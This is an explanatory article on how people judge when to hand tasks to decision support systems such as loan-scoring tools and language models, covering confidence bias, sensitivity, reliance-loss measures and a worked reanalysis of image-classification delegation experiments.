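# Errors of self-judgement in offloading tasks to decision support systems, and overestimation of what the systems can do

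## What a person must judge before offloading a task

A decision support system is software that gives a person an answer, a recommendation or an estimate on a task the person could also do alone. Examples include credit-scoring programs and language models that draft a plan or answer a legal question. People with such a system decide many times a day which work to give it, mostly without much thought. Psychologists, engineers and information-systems researchers have studied how people make these decisions and how they err, either by misjudging their own work or by expecting the system to do more than it can.

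*Knowing (Not) to Know*, an information-systems study of professionals who could hand predictions to an AI model, gives the example of a loan officer who has to predict whether applicants will repay. She can judge an applicant from the file herself or let the system classify the case. Which is better depends on how often she is right about applicants of this sort, how often the system is right, and how much work she saves by delegating. She knows none of this for certain when she has to choose. She finds out whether she was right when the loan falls due, perhaps years later, and she may never find out about an applicant she turned away.

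### Offloading, delegation and advice

Offloading, a term from cognitive psychology, means using an outside aid to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the early experiments, defined it as using physical action to change the information processing a task requires, so that the task is less mentally demanding. Examples include tilting one's head to see a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Typing a question into a language model also fits the definition.

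Delegation is a form of offloading in which the system's answer replaces the person's own. The professionals in *Knowing (Not) to Know* delegated by assigning each case to themselves or to the model before seeing its prediction, and they could neither change the prediction nor take the case back. A person who takes advice sees the answer before deciding how to use it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan events such as a camping trip and gave them a button that fetched a plan from GPT-4, then a current language model. Participants could copy the plan, borrow a few lines or ignore it.

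Someone who delegates a task relies on their judgement of how well the system handles cases of that kind. Someone who takes advice can still inspect each answer, so a wrong opinion of the system does no harm as long as they catch the bad answers. If they don't check the advice, they are in effect delegating. People often don't check carefully enough. Colombatto and colleagues removed one key step from every GPT-4 plan, and the people who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but missed key information.

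Overreliance means using a system when one would have done better without it, and underreliance means not using it when it would have done better. Engineers have long called these misuse and disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on operators and machines, gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

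Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" when people rely less on an algorithm than on a human adviser, especially after seeing the algorithm err, and "algorithm appreciation" when people rely more on the algorithm. Neither is a mistake in itself, since a person benefits from aversion when the algorithm is poor.

### Monitoring and control

To choose well, the loan officer has to judge her own thinking. Psychologists call this metacognition, and a model that Nelson and Narens published in 1990 divides it into monitoring and control. As she recalls similar clients and weighs income against debts, monitoring gives her a running sense of how likely she is to be right. Control is using that sense to decide whether to read on, settle on an answer, give up, or pass the case to the system.

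People monitor their own judgement without access to the correct answer, so they rely on cues. *Knowing (Not) to Know* lists several from earlier psychological work: how easily a judgement came to mind, whether the case looks familiar, and whether the facts fit together or something is surprising. These cues are good enough that people's confidence tracks their accuracy better than chance, even without feedback. But they can also mislead, since a loan file that resembles many others is easy to read whether or not the applicant will repay. Information-systems researchers use the term metaknowledge for knowing which things one knows.

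### Bias and sensitivity

Confidence can be wrong in two largely unrelated ways, as an example shows. Ruth and Tom answer the same ten questions and say after each one how sure they are. Each gets six right, an accuracy of 60%. Ruth says 60% every time. Tom says 95% for each of the six he got right and 75% for each of the four he got wrong, an average of 87%.

Bias is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ruth's bias is zero. Tom's is 27 percentage points, so he is overconfident. If his average confidence were below 60%, he would be underconfident. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. Tom's sensitivity is perfect, and Ruth has none.

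Suppose a system gets 70% of such questions right, and both decide to hand over every question on which they feel less than 70% sure. Ruth hands over all ten and can expect seven right, one more than before. Tom hands over nothing and stays at six, although he gave his lowest ratings to exactly the four questions he got wrong. If he were told to hand over the four answers he was least sure of, he would keep his six and, if the system does as well on those four as on the rest, gain nearly three more. Ruth, given the same instruction, would have to choose at random. Bias thus mainly affects how much a person hands over, while sensitivity affects whether they hand over the right cases. Tom only needs to lower all his ratings, but Ruth could not work out which questions to hand over by adjusting her average.

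A third term, calibration, means agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When confidence is well calibrated, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. Ruth is perfectly calibrated, which shows that calibration alone guarantees little. The meanings of these terms vary between fields. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, for example, uses "metacognitive calibration" for what is here called bias and "metacognitive resolution" for sensitivity.

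A person can misjudge the system in the same two ways. Lee and See consider whether a person's level of trust in a machine matches what the machine can do, and whether that trust rises and falls with the machine's capability. A loan officer might know the system's average success rate exactly and still not notice that it does badly with new clients. This mistake does the most harm when she and the system fail on different cases, which is called complementarity, because a good division of work then beats either alone.

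### What the choice rests on

Risko and Gilbert explained offloading in terms of metacognition. As *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* (Grinschgl, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2020) restates their account, people choose between their own heads and an outside aid based on what they believe about their own ability and about the aid. Real ability and the aid's real quality affect the choice only as far as these beliefs reflect them. The beliefs "do not always match reality", according to the publisher's summary of Risko and Gilbert's review, which Neuroscience News carried in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. Either belief can be wrong while the other is right. If both are wrong in the same direction, the errors may cancel, so someone who overrates herself and the system by the same amount can still hand over the right cases.

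Two lines of evidence support the account. In *Toward a Metacognitive Account of Cognitive Offloading* (2016), Dunn and Risko showed people arrays of rotated words and recorded when they turned themselves to match. The turning did not follow its measured advantages and disadvantages. The second line comes from memory experiments that Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues review in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (2022). People did a memory task unaided, rated their own performance, and then repeated the task with the option of setting reminders. Those with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory actually was. In one experiment, the ratings were unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.01) but still predicted who would set reminders.

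These are correlations, and experiments that tried to change people's behaviour by changing their beliefs about their memory have had mixed results. Grinschgl and colleagues gave 159 students three memory tests and told some of them invented scores, around the 20th percentile for one group and the 80th for another. The students believed the scores. They then copied colour patterns from one window on a screen to another, and could either memorise a pattern or keep looking back at it. The groups looked back equally often. In an experiment by Gilbert and others, which Grinschgl and colleagues also describe, however, harder practice trials or discouraging feedback lowered people's confidence in their memory, and they set more reminders.

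A plausible reason for the difference is that the practice trials came from the same task on which people then made their choice, whereas the invented scores came from other tests. If so, how the task feels matters more than people's general opinion of their memory. Grinschgl and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that researchers study such experiences as well as beliefs. The loan officer would then be little affected by a low score on an annual skills test, but she would turn to the system when a file felt difficult.

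### Trust weighed against self-confidence

Engineering psychologists had a similar idea two decades earlier. In the dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers, any of which they could replace with manual control. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control as they worked. A statistical model based on these two ratings and each operator's standing preference accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much they used the controllers.

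The standard hypothesis, which comes from Lee and Moray's papers of 1992 and 1994, is that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the work by hand. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. For instance, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on.

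People's decisions to use automation seem to depend less on their actual ability than on how they judge it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviews the few studies of automation that people may switch on or off. One study found no correlation between unaided accuracy and use of the automation. In another, people who planned routes badly on their own were no more likely to use the route-planning aid than people who planned them well. In Patton's own experiments, use rose with the difference between trust in the automation and self-confidence.

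Not all experiments have had the same result. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment in which 80 students sorted faulty products from good ones by the length of bars on a screen. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 70% of the time. The researchers set the difficulty so that students' unaided accuracy would fall between the two. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but their self-confidence made no difference, and those with the weaker aid used it when they would have done better to ignore it. Patton attributes the result to individual differences, but the set-up may matter more. The aid's cue appeared under every picture, so the students never had to choose between the aid and themselves, and Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that they treated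 it as a teammate whose opinion should count for something.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* departs from the hypothesis in the opposite direction, proposing that people ask only whether they are good enough themselves and do not compare themselves with the system. It builds on a framework for delegation to AI that Baird and Maruping published in 2021, in which people assess the task and themselves before they delegate. The paper adds that this assessment produces a feeling of confidence, and that people delegate when that feeling is low. The event planners fit the older hypothesis better, since those who asked for the GPT-4 plan had both more confidence in the system and less in themselves.

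How people decide whether to offload a task is therefore unsettled, and may depend on whether the system's answer is already on the screen. It is clearer how they should decide. A loan officer who gets 60% of a certain kind of case right should hand those cases to a system that gets 80% right and keep them herself if the system gets only 50% right, at least when handing them over has no other downside. Her self-confidence is the same with either system, so if she relies on it alone, she will make the wrong choice with one of them, even if she knows her own ability perfectly.

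### Four judgements

The officer has to judge how well she would do the task herself, how well the system would do it, and how much time and effort she would save by using it. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) includes effort in a simple computational model of reminders. Keeping something in mind uses up limited capacity, setting a reminder takes a small physical effort, and the person weighs both against the value of remembering. Using a decision support system also takes time and effort, since someone has to frame the request, wait for the answer and read it, and checking the answer properly can take as long as doing the task. People respond to such demands. Grinschgl and colleagues cite studies that found more offloading onto a tablet when the device reacted quickly and smoothly.

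Fourth, the officer must judge how much she already relies on the system. If she believes she uses it only for difficult applicants but accepts its verdict on most applicants, she will see no reason to change. The students given invented memory scores show that such beliefs can be wrong. Those told that their memory was below average said afterwards that they had relied more on looking back at the pattern, but they had looked back no more often than the other students.

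## Working out which cases should be handed over

A fair way to judge the loan officer's decision about whether to hand over a case is to compare how often she and the system are right about similar applicants. She can meet this standard even if the loan goes bad.

### The rule for a single case

For each way of dealing with a case, she multiplies the chance of a right answer by what a right answer is worth and subtracts the cost. She should hand the case over if

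*system's chance of being right × value of a right answer − cost of using the system*

is greater than

*own chance of being right × value of a right answer − cost of doing the work oneself.*

Suppose a right answer is worth $200 to the bank. The officer is right 70% of the time and spends $30 worth of her time on a file, which gives 0.70 × 200 − 30 = $110. The system is right 65% of the time and takes up $5 worth of her time, which gives 0.65 × 200 − 5 = $125. She should hand the case over, although the system is less accurate than she is. If a right answer were worth $1,000, the results would be $670 for her and $645 for the system, and she should keep the case.

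Many studies ignore how serious each mistake is. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, so a person should follow their own answer or the system's, whichever is more likely to be right. If the system reports its confidence on each case, the person should switch to its answer once that confidence reaches the level where the system is as likely to be right as they are. The model can also weight some mistakes more heavily than others. This matters in lending, where a system that is right more often than the loan officer can still be the worse choice if most of its mistakes are bad loans.

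The officer can also hand the case over and check the result. The relevant chance of a right answer is then the chance after checking, and checking takes effort beyond what using the system requires. Suppose the system assigns 40 applicants to risk grades and gets 30 right. The officer checks all 40, corrects three of the ten wrong grades and changes one right grade to a wrong one, leaving 32 right. At ten minutes a check, she has spent 400 minutes to gain two right grades. Checking everything is worthwhile only if each additional right grade is worth more than 200 minutes of her time, though she might do better by checking only the grades that look odd. Sometimes checking isn't possible. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that act without review, for instance because the person and the system have no time to communicate before each action.

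### A hundred applicants

Suppose the officer has to assign each of 100 applicants to one of five risk grades. Sixty are salaried employees (type A), of whom she grades 90% correctly and the system 80%. The other 40 are self-employed (type B), of whom she grades 45% correctly and the system 75%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every correct grade is worth the same and that it costs nothing either to grade a case herself or to hand it to the system.

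| Applicants handed over | Right grades from the officer | Right grades from the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| All 100 | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| 40 picked at random | 43.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| The 40 self-employed | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| 40 of the salaried | 36 | 32 | 68 |

The best split gives each type of applicant to whichever grades it better, the officer or the system, and yields 84 right grades. If the officer thinks the system is nearly perfect, she hands over everything and gets 78. That is more than she gets working alone, so she may never find out that she could have got six more right. If she hands over 40 applicants at random, they include 24 salaried and 16 self-employed ones on average. The system gets 78% of those 40 right and she gets 72% of the other 60 right, for a total of 74.4. This is lower than if she had handed over all of them, even though 40 is the right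 number to hand over.

A wrong belief about one's own accuracy does harm only when it changes the choice. If the officer thought she graded 70% of the self-employed correctly, she would be overestimating herself by 25 percentage points, but she would still hand them over if she knew that the system gets 75% right. If she thought she got 76% right, she would keep them and lose 12 right grades. She would lose the same 12 if she thought she got 95% right, because the loss depends on the real difference in accuracy between her and the system. Finding that people are badly overconfident is therefore not enough to show that they delegate badly, and a small further error can lose many right grades if it raises someone's estimate of their own accuracy above the system's.

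The example also shows why a system's average accuracy is the wrong measure to use when accuracy varies between cases. An officer who knows that the system averages 78% and that she averages 72% will hand over every case. She might also buy the wrong system. Suppose a rival product gets 70% of salaried applicants right and 85% of the self-employed. Its average is only 76%, but if she uses it for the self-employed and grades the rest herself, together they get 54 + 34 = 88% right. Greenwood and colleagues prove more generally that a system designed for the cases people will give it can be more useful, by an arbitrarily large margin, than the system that is most accurate on its own. Their example is a flight-booking agent. If users never trust it with business trips, its designer should train it to do well on personal ones, even if it gets worse at business travel.

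All this assumes that the officer can tell the two types apart. In the model that Greenwood and colleagues use, people see only some features of a case and must treat cases that look alike the same way. If the files don't show who is self-employed, the officer can't separate the cases, and handing over all of them is the right decision. She still gets only 78, but she hasn't made an error of judgement.

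Overrating the system and underrating oneself lead to the same behaviour. For example, two officers might both hand over the salaried applicants. One knows that she grades 90% of them correctly but thinks the system gets 97% right. The other knows that the system gets 80% right but thinks she gets only 75%. Each ends up with six fewer correct grades. Publishing the system's true accuracy would correct the first officer's mistake but wouldn't help the second, who already knows that figure. An experiment that records only what people hand over can't distinguish the two errors, so researchers also have to ask people how accurate they think they are and how accurate they think the system is.

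Researchers also have to measure people's choices about when to offload, because people can choose badly even when they judge their own abilities accurately. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which children had to remember either one item or three and could set reminders. Those under nine knew they were more likely to forget when they had three items, yet they set reminders equally often in both conditions. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, therefore report two scores for adults in a task where items remembered with reminders earn fewer points: the gap between how well people think they remember and how well they do, and the gap between their use of reminders and the use that would have earned them the most points.

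### Measuring the loss

Many experiments on advice measure reliance by how each case turned out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the usual scheme, in which people answer first, then see the system's advice and may change their answer. It counts giving up a right answer for wrong advice as overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice as incorrect self-reliance. Cases in which the person and the system agree from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or simply thought the same.

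This scheme penalises good decisions that turn out badly. Suppose that, within each type of applicant, the officer's mistakes and the system's are independent. Among the 40 self-employed, the system will be wrong and the officer right about 4.5 times (0.25 × 0.45 × 40). Among the 60 salaried, the officer will be wrong and the system right about 4.8 times (0.10 × 0.80 × 60). An officer who makes the best possible split would therefore be counted as making more than nine errors of reliance. To avoid these errors, she would need to know in advance which individual cases she and the system would each get wrong, and she would then get 93.3 right.

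*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contradiction that comes from judging reliance by outcomes. When people with advice do better than they would alone but worse than the system alone, they seem to rely on the system too little. Yet researchers who look at individual cases find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they classify as overreliance.

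Their alternative compares people's results with two fixed points. The lower point is the score of the person or the system alone, whichever is higher (78 in the example). Anyone could reach it by always relying on the better of the two, but many teams fall short. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) puts the share of human-AI teams that underperform at 70%. The upper point is the score a perfectly rational person would get by choosing case by case with the information available (84 in the example).

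Guo and colleagues then divide the distance from the upper point into two parts. Suppose the officer hands over 60 applicants at random and gets 75.6 right. An officer who chose perfectly but also had to hand over 60 would pick all 40 self-employed applicants and 20 of the salaried ones, and would get 82 right. The first officer has lost 2 correct grades by handing over too many applicants (reliance loss) and 6.4 by handing over the wrong ones (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues defined these losses for people who see the system's advice before deciding, but the arithmetic also works for delegation.

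The division changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI model about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the model too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Their main estimate of the upper point is generous because it assumes a perfect chooser could have known the outcome of each question, but they report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusion. If they are right, lowering people's general trust in the model would have helped little, and people needed help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

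A second reanalysis shows why researchers should compute the two points before they run a study. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI model that was much more accurate than they were. Choosing perfectly between person and model would have improved only slightly on following the model every time, so the experiment could show people failing to defer but gave them almost no chance to do better by dividing the work.

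### Measuring errors of confidence

To explain a bad choice, researchers need to know what people believed, so they usually ask for a confidence rating with each answer. Suppose the officer grades ten more applicants and says how sure she is each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Signed confidence error is another name for bias. If a person's average confidence is 70% and she gets seven out of ten right, the error is zero and her self-judgement looks perfect by this measure.

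*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard formula for calibration error, which groups answers of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. When the officer said 90%, she was right 80% of the time, and when she said 50%, she was right 60% of the time. Both gaps are 10 points, so that is her calibration error. The signed error didn't show this because her overconfidence on one group cancelled her underconfidence on the other. Calibration error doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident, so studies need to report both measures.

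Researchers often measure sensitivity by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The officer has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in eight pairs, the ratings are equal in ten, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in three. Ties usually count as half, so her AUC is (8 + 5) ÷ 21, or about 0.62. Someone whose ratings are unrelated to whether the answers are right scores 0.5, and someone who always gives right answers the higher rating scores 1.

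People can be only slightly better than chance at telling when a system is right. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that answers from three older language models were correct. Participants who relied on the models' explanations alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78.

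Some studies instead report a single number, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower scores are better. The officer's score is 0.21. A colleague who also got seven right but said 70% every time would score 0.21 too, although his ratings can't be used to choose which answers to hand over. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) shows how to split the score into parts. One part depends only on accuracy and is 0.21 for both of them. The officer's score then falls by 0.01 because she can tell her better answers from her worse ones and rises by 0.01 because she is poorly calibrated, which leaves it at 0.21.

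Someone who rates their memory 8 out of 10 and does badly on a test may be reluctant to give themselves a low mark, or may be unable to tell when their memory fails them. A study that asks people only once how good they are cannot separate these errors, so Fleming and Lau recommend collecting a confidence rating with every answer.

Sensitivity is hard to measure well because it depends partly on how good people are at the task. Someone who is only guessing cannot tell their lucky guesses from their unlucky ones, so a low AUC in a group of novices may reflect the difficulty of the task more than poor insight. Fleming and Lau favour a measure of efficiency, which compares people's sensitivity with the best anyone could achieve at the same level of performance.

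Every measure has some flaw. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 of them on existing data. He corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings, lowering them for right answers and raising them for wrong ones, and all 17 scores fell, as they should. But with 50 answers per person, the average drop was only about a third of the score's normal random variation, and it took 400 answers for the drop to match that variation. Most of the measures also had poor test-retest reliability, meaning that a person's score on one occasion was a weak guide to their score on another. An AUC computed from a few dozen answers is therefore of little use for deciding whether an individual officer has good insight, although averages over many people are more dependable.

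### Goals other than accuracy

In the example of the hundred applicants, errors were easy to define because only right grades mattered. Real officers also have to consider other things, such as their time. If grading a salaried applicant takes half an hour, an officer who hands over all 60 saves 30 hours but gets six fewer right grades. She may reasonably accept that trade, and under the rule she is right to do so if five hours of her time are worth more than one right grade.

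Both physical and mental effort affect how many reminders people set. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) made reminders more laborious to set, and people set fewer of them however much they had to remember. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment that used pay to separate mental effort from mistaken beliefs. Paying people for good results reduced their excess use of reminders but did not eliminate it. If they had set too many only because they underrated their memory, payment should have made no difference, since they would have believed they were already choosing well. The reduction suggests that they had partly been avoiding the effort of remembering, but some excess remained, so effort was not the whole explanation.

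If a researcher can explain any choice by a hidden drawback of the alternative, no choice will count as an error. Experimenters deal with this by fixing the goal in advance. Ngai and Gilbert, for instance, paid a bonus to participants who scored in the top half. Outside the laboratory, it helps to examine people's beliefs separately from their goals. An officer who knows the system's accuracy and accepts six fewer correct grades to save 30 hours has made a trade-off. If she thinks the system never errs, she is mistaken about how many correct grades she is giving up, however much she values her time.

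Some motives don't fit the rule so easily. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* points out that reminders usually work almost every time, while memory is unreliable, so a person who sets one is also choosing certainty. People often prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with a higher average payoff, such as $3,000 for sure over an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. Others accept a worse outcome to stay in charge. Greenwood and colleagues show how to extend their model to include a "control premium", the extra value people place on deciding for themselves. Responsibility is one reason to want control. An officer who has to explain a refusal to the applicant may want to have read the file herself, even if the system would have graded it better.

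Practice is a different reason to keep cases, because it affects how accurate she will be later. Suppose she keeps the self-employed applicants to learn from them, and her accuracy on this type rises from 45% to 85% after the first hundred applicants. Compared with using the system, she gets 12 fewer grades right while she learns, then four more right in every hundred applicants, so she breaks even after another 300. That could be worthwhile for a trainee but not for someone about to retire. If she improves only to 70%, she never makes up the 12 unless the system becomes unavailable.

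Researchers disagree about how much skill people lose by offloading. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports that offloading improved people's performance on the task but left them remembering less, and Ngai and Gilbert cite research suggesting that heavy use of satellite navigation may weaken people's ability to find their own way. Gilbert and colleagues think such fears are overstated because they rely on inferring lasting harm from short experiments. They also consider what people lose by refusing help. In one study they review, people forgot about 45% of items when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders.

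## Telling which cases one will get wrong

The officer who gets 84 of her hundred applicants right knows beforehand that she is weak on the self-employed. Most people have no such record of their mistakes, so they keep a case or hand it over depending on how sure they feel about it. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports that people delegate badly in this way, while a system delegates to people well. The working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, dates from 2019, and its revised version describes four experiments.

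### A hundred images

The participants, workers on the online job market Mechanical Turk, assigned each of 100 photographs to one of ten categories, each with a name and 13 sample pictures. The system, a 2016 image classifier called GoogLeNet Inception v3, classified 77 of the photographs correctly.

In August 2018, 154 people classified images and could press a button to delegate an image to the system. They knew the system's accuracy from the start but never saw its answers, which counted as their own. Each correct answer earned them five cents, whether they or the system had given it. Another 149 people had no button and classified every image themselves, as did a third group of 146. For the third group, the researchers worked out afterwards what would have happened if the system had chosen which images to give them.

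| Who classified the images | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the system | 74.0% |
| System alone | 77.0% |
| System that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible split, with hindsight | 89.9% |

People with the button did about two points better than people without it, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They would have done better still if they had pressed it a hundred times. When the system delegated to people, the joint result was ten points higher than the system's result alone, and it fell below 77% with only three of the 146 people.

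For each image, the system computed a score for every category, which can be read as the probability that the category is right. If the highest score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone, the image went to the person. Otherwise the system's answer stood. The loan officer should likewise compare her own chance of being right with the other party's, but the rule used people's average accuracy for every image, however hard people found that image.

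Such a rule works only if the scores are related to accuracy. They averaged 0.769 over the 100 images, almost exactly the share the system got right, so the system was neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. Any threshold between 0.65 and 0.81 gave a joint accuracy above 84%, so the exact choice mattered little.

In 2021 Fügener and colleagues tested the rule on images unlike those the system had learned from. Lowering the resolution of the photographs reduced the system's accuracy from 77% to 54%. A new group of people working alone got 48% right. With a threshold of 0.50, the system and a person together got about 63% right. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the results, but every threshold below 0.95 beat both the person and the system. People who could delegate these images delegated fewer than 8% of them and got 51% right.

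In both experiments, the results of delegation by the system were calculated from answers that people had given to all 100 images, so no one was given only the hard ones. Fügener and colleagues think such work could be more interesting, because the easy images are boring. It could also be more tiring, and people might then answer less accurately than the calculation assumes.

### Delegating by feel

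People might have delegated badly because they had no good strategy, because they didn't want to use the system, or because they couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. The second experiment was meant to separate these explanations. Its 453 participants rated their certainty about every image from 1 to 4. One group had the button but no advice. Another group also got advice to delegate every image they rated below 4. The last group had no button, and every image they rated below 4 went to the system automatically.

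| Group | Images delegated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Button only | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Strategy explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Strategy enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Delegation more than doubled, but accuracy rose by less than three points. Only the enforced group did significantly better than the group that had just the button (p = 0.048), but its half-point lead over the system working alone could be due to chance (p = 0.48).

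In all three groups, people delegated an image more often the less sure they felt about it, but their certainty did not always match how hard the image was. Fügener and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of people in the first experiment who had recognised the image unaided, and looked separately at images above and below 70%. Among the 59 easier images, certainty followed difficulty closely. On the fitted line, average certainty rises from 3.0 for an image that 75% of people recognise to 3.7 for one that 95% recognise. Among the 41 harder images, the line is almost flat, rising only from 2.8 for an image that 20% recognise to 2.9 for one that 60% recognise. Delegation also followed difficulty on the easier images, but on the harder ones people delegated as if at random.

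Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge. They argue that the participants were willing to use the system and consistently applied a sensible rule, but based their decisions on feelings that were a poor guide to the hard images.

### What the certainty ratings were worth

The same experiment provides evidence that people's feelings of certainty were quite a good guide to whether they were right. In the group with only the button, people's accuracy on the images they kept rose steadily with their certainty.

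| Stated certainty | Right answers among images kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 87% |

People with no sensitivity would have been equally accurate on every row. Other research also indicates that some sensitivity is normal. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with users of language-model assistants, computed an AUC for each participant from confidence ratings on a final test. The average AUC was above chance (0.5) in every condition and reached 0.75 in one. Each participant answered only six questions, so the individual values are rough, but the averages are based on hundreds of people.

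The flat line and the rising figures in the table can both be right because they measure different things. The line shows how sure people feel on average about an image, while sensitivity is whether a person feels surer about the images she gets right. If half of all people recognise a certain spaniel and half recognise a certain beetle, average certainty could be the same for both images, even though the people who recognise each one know they are right.

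This does not fully explain the flat line. If people always felt surer when they were right, average certainty would still rise somewhat from images that few recognise to images that many recognise. Some of the hardest photographs probably misled people into a wrong answer that felt right. But 41 images are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The data are compatible with a rise of about one certainty point over the whole range of difficulty, though not with the 3.5 points that the easier images suggest.

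The results of the group in which the strategy was enforced give an estimate of how useful the ratings were for delegation. People in this group kept 66.5 images on average, and the system received the other 33.5. If they got 87% of theirs right, like the people in the table who rated their certainty 4, they contributed 57.9 correct answers. The group's total was 77.5, so the other 19.6 must have come from the system. That is about 59% of the images it received, far below the 77% that everyone had been told to expect.

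The people themselves would have done worse on the images they handed over. If they were as good as the unaided participants in the first experiment, they would have got 71.7 right in all, and therefore only about 14 of these 33.5, or 41%. Their ratings thus separated images on which they were 87% accurate from images on which they would have been 41% accurate. The images they handed over included about 20 of the 28 mistakes they would have made alone. Handing over a third of the images at random would have brought the total correct to 73.5, four fewer than they achieved.

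### Images that were hard for both

On these figures, the enforced strategy disappointed mainly because of how the system performed on the images people handed over. If the system had been 77% accurate on those images, the group would have scored almost 84%. The group lost about six points because many of the images that made people unsure were also hard for the system, since a blurred or half-hidden object is difficult for any observer.

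The figure of 59% depends on people having rated their certainty honestly. Fügener and colleagues found higher certainty ratings in the enforced group and suspect that some people claimed to be certain to stop the system from taking the image away. Their fitted lines give an average certainty on a hard image of about 3.2 in this group and 2.8 in the group with the button. People who inflated their ratings would have kept some images they were likely to get wrong. If only 80% of the kept answers were right, the system must have got about 73% of its share right, and the overlap in difficulty would almost disappear.

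The first experiment allows a check that doesn't depend on ratings. One can calculate how often people and the system failed on the same image from the accuracy of each alone and the share of images that at least one of them got right.

| Per 100 images | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 58.8 | 12.9 |
| Person wrong | 18.2 | 10.1 |

The system was right on 82% of the images the person got right, but on only 64% of those the person got wrong. Both failed on 10.1 images, compared with the 6.5 expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. So some images were hard for both, although the overlap was far from complete.

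Shared difficulty cannot explain why the system delegated so much better than people did, because it affects delegation in both directions. The best possible score of 89.9% already counts the ten images that both got wrong as lost, and either side would have reached it by handing over exactly the images it was about to get wrong. Using its scores to delegate, the system gained 10 of the 12.9 extra right answers it could have gained, whereas people using their own certainty, with the strategy enforced, gained about 6 of 18.

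Fügener and colleagues are therefore right that people's self-knowledge was the weaker guide, but "lack" overstates how weak it was. People could often tell when they were likely to be wrong. They were worse at identifying the images that they would get wrong and the system would get right, and they had little information to judge by, since they knew only the system's average performance. Part of the gap may also come from the rating scale. The system's scores varied continuously, whereas people had four ratings to choose from and gave two-thirds of the images the highest, so they could not report feeling slightly less sure about some of those images.

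The advice may have been too simple. The researchers told people to hand over images rated 1 to 3 because they expected people's accuracy on those images to be below the system's 77%, but that figure was the system's average over all images. People who kept images rated 3 got 68% of them right. If the system got only 59% of the images rated 1 to 3 right, some of those images would have been better left with the person. The data don't show how many, because the system presumably did better on images rated 3 than on images rated 1.

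A system designed for the images people hesitated over might have helped them more. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best design for such a system is hard in general, because changing what it does in one kind of case can change which cases people should give it. But they found efficient methods for several broad classes of problem.

### Too little delegation

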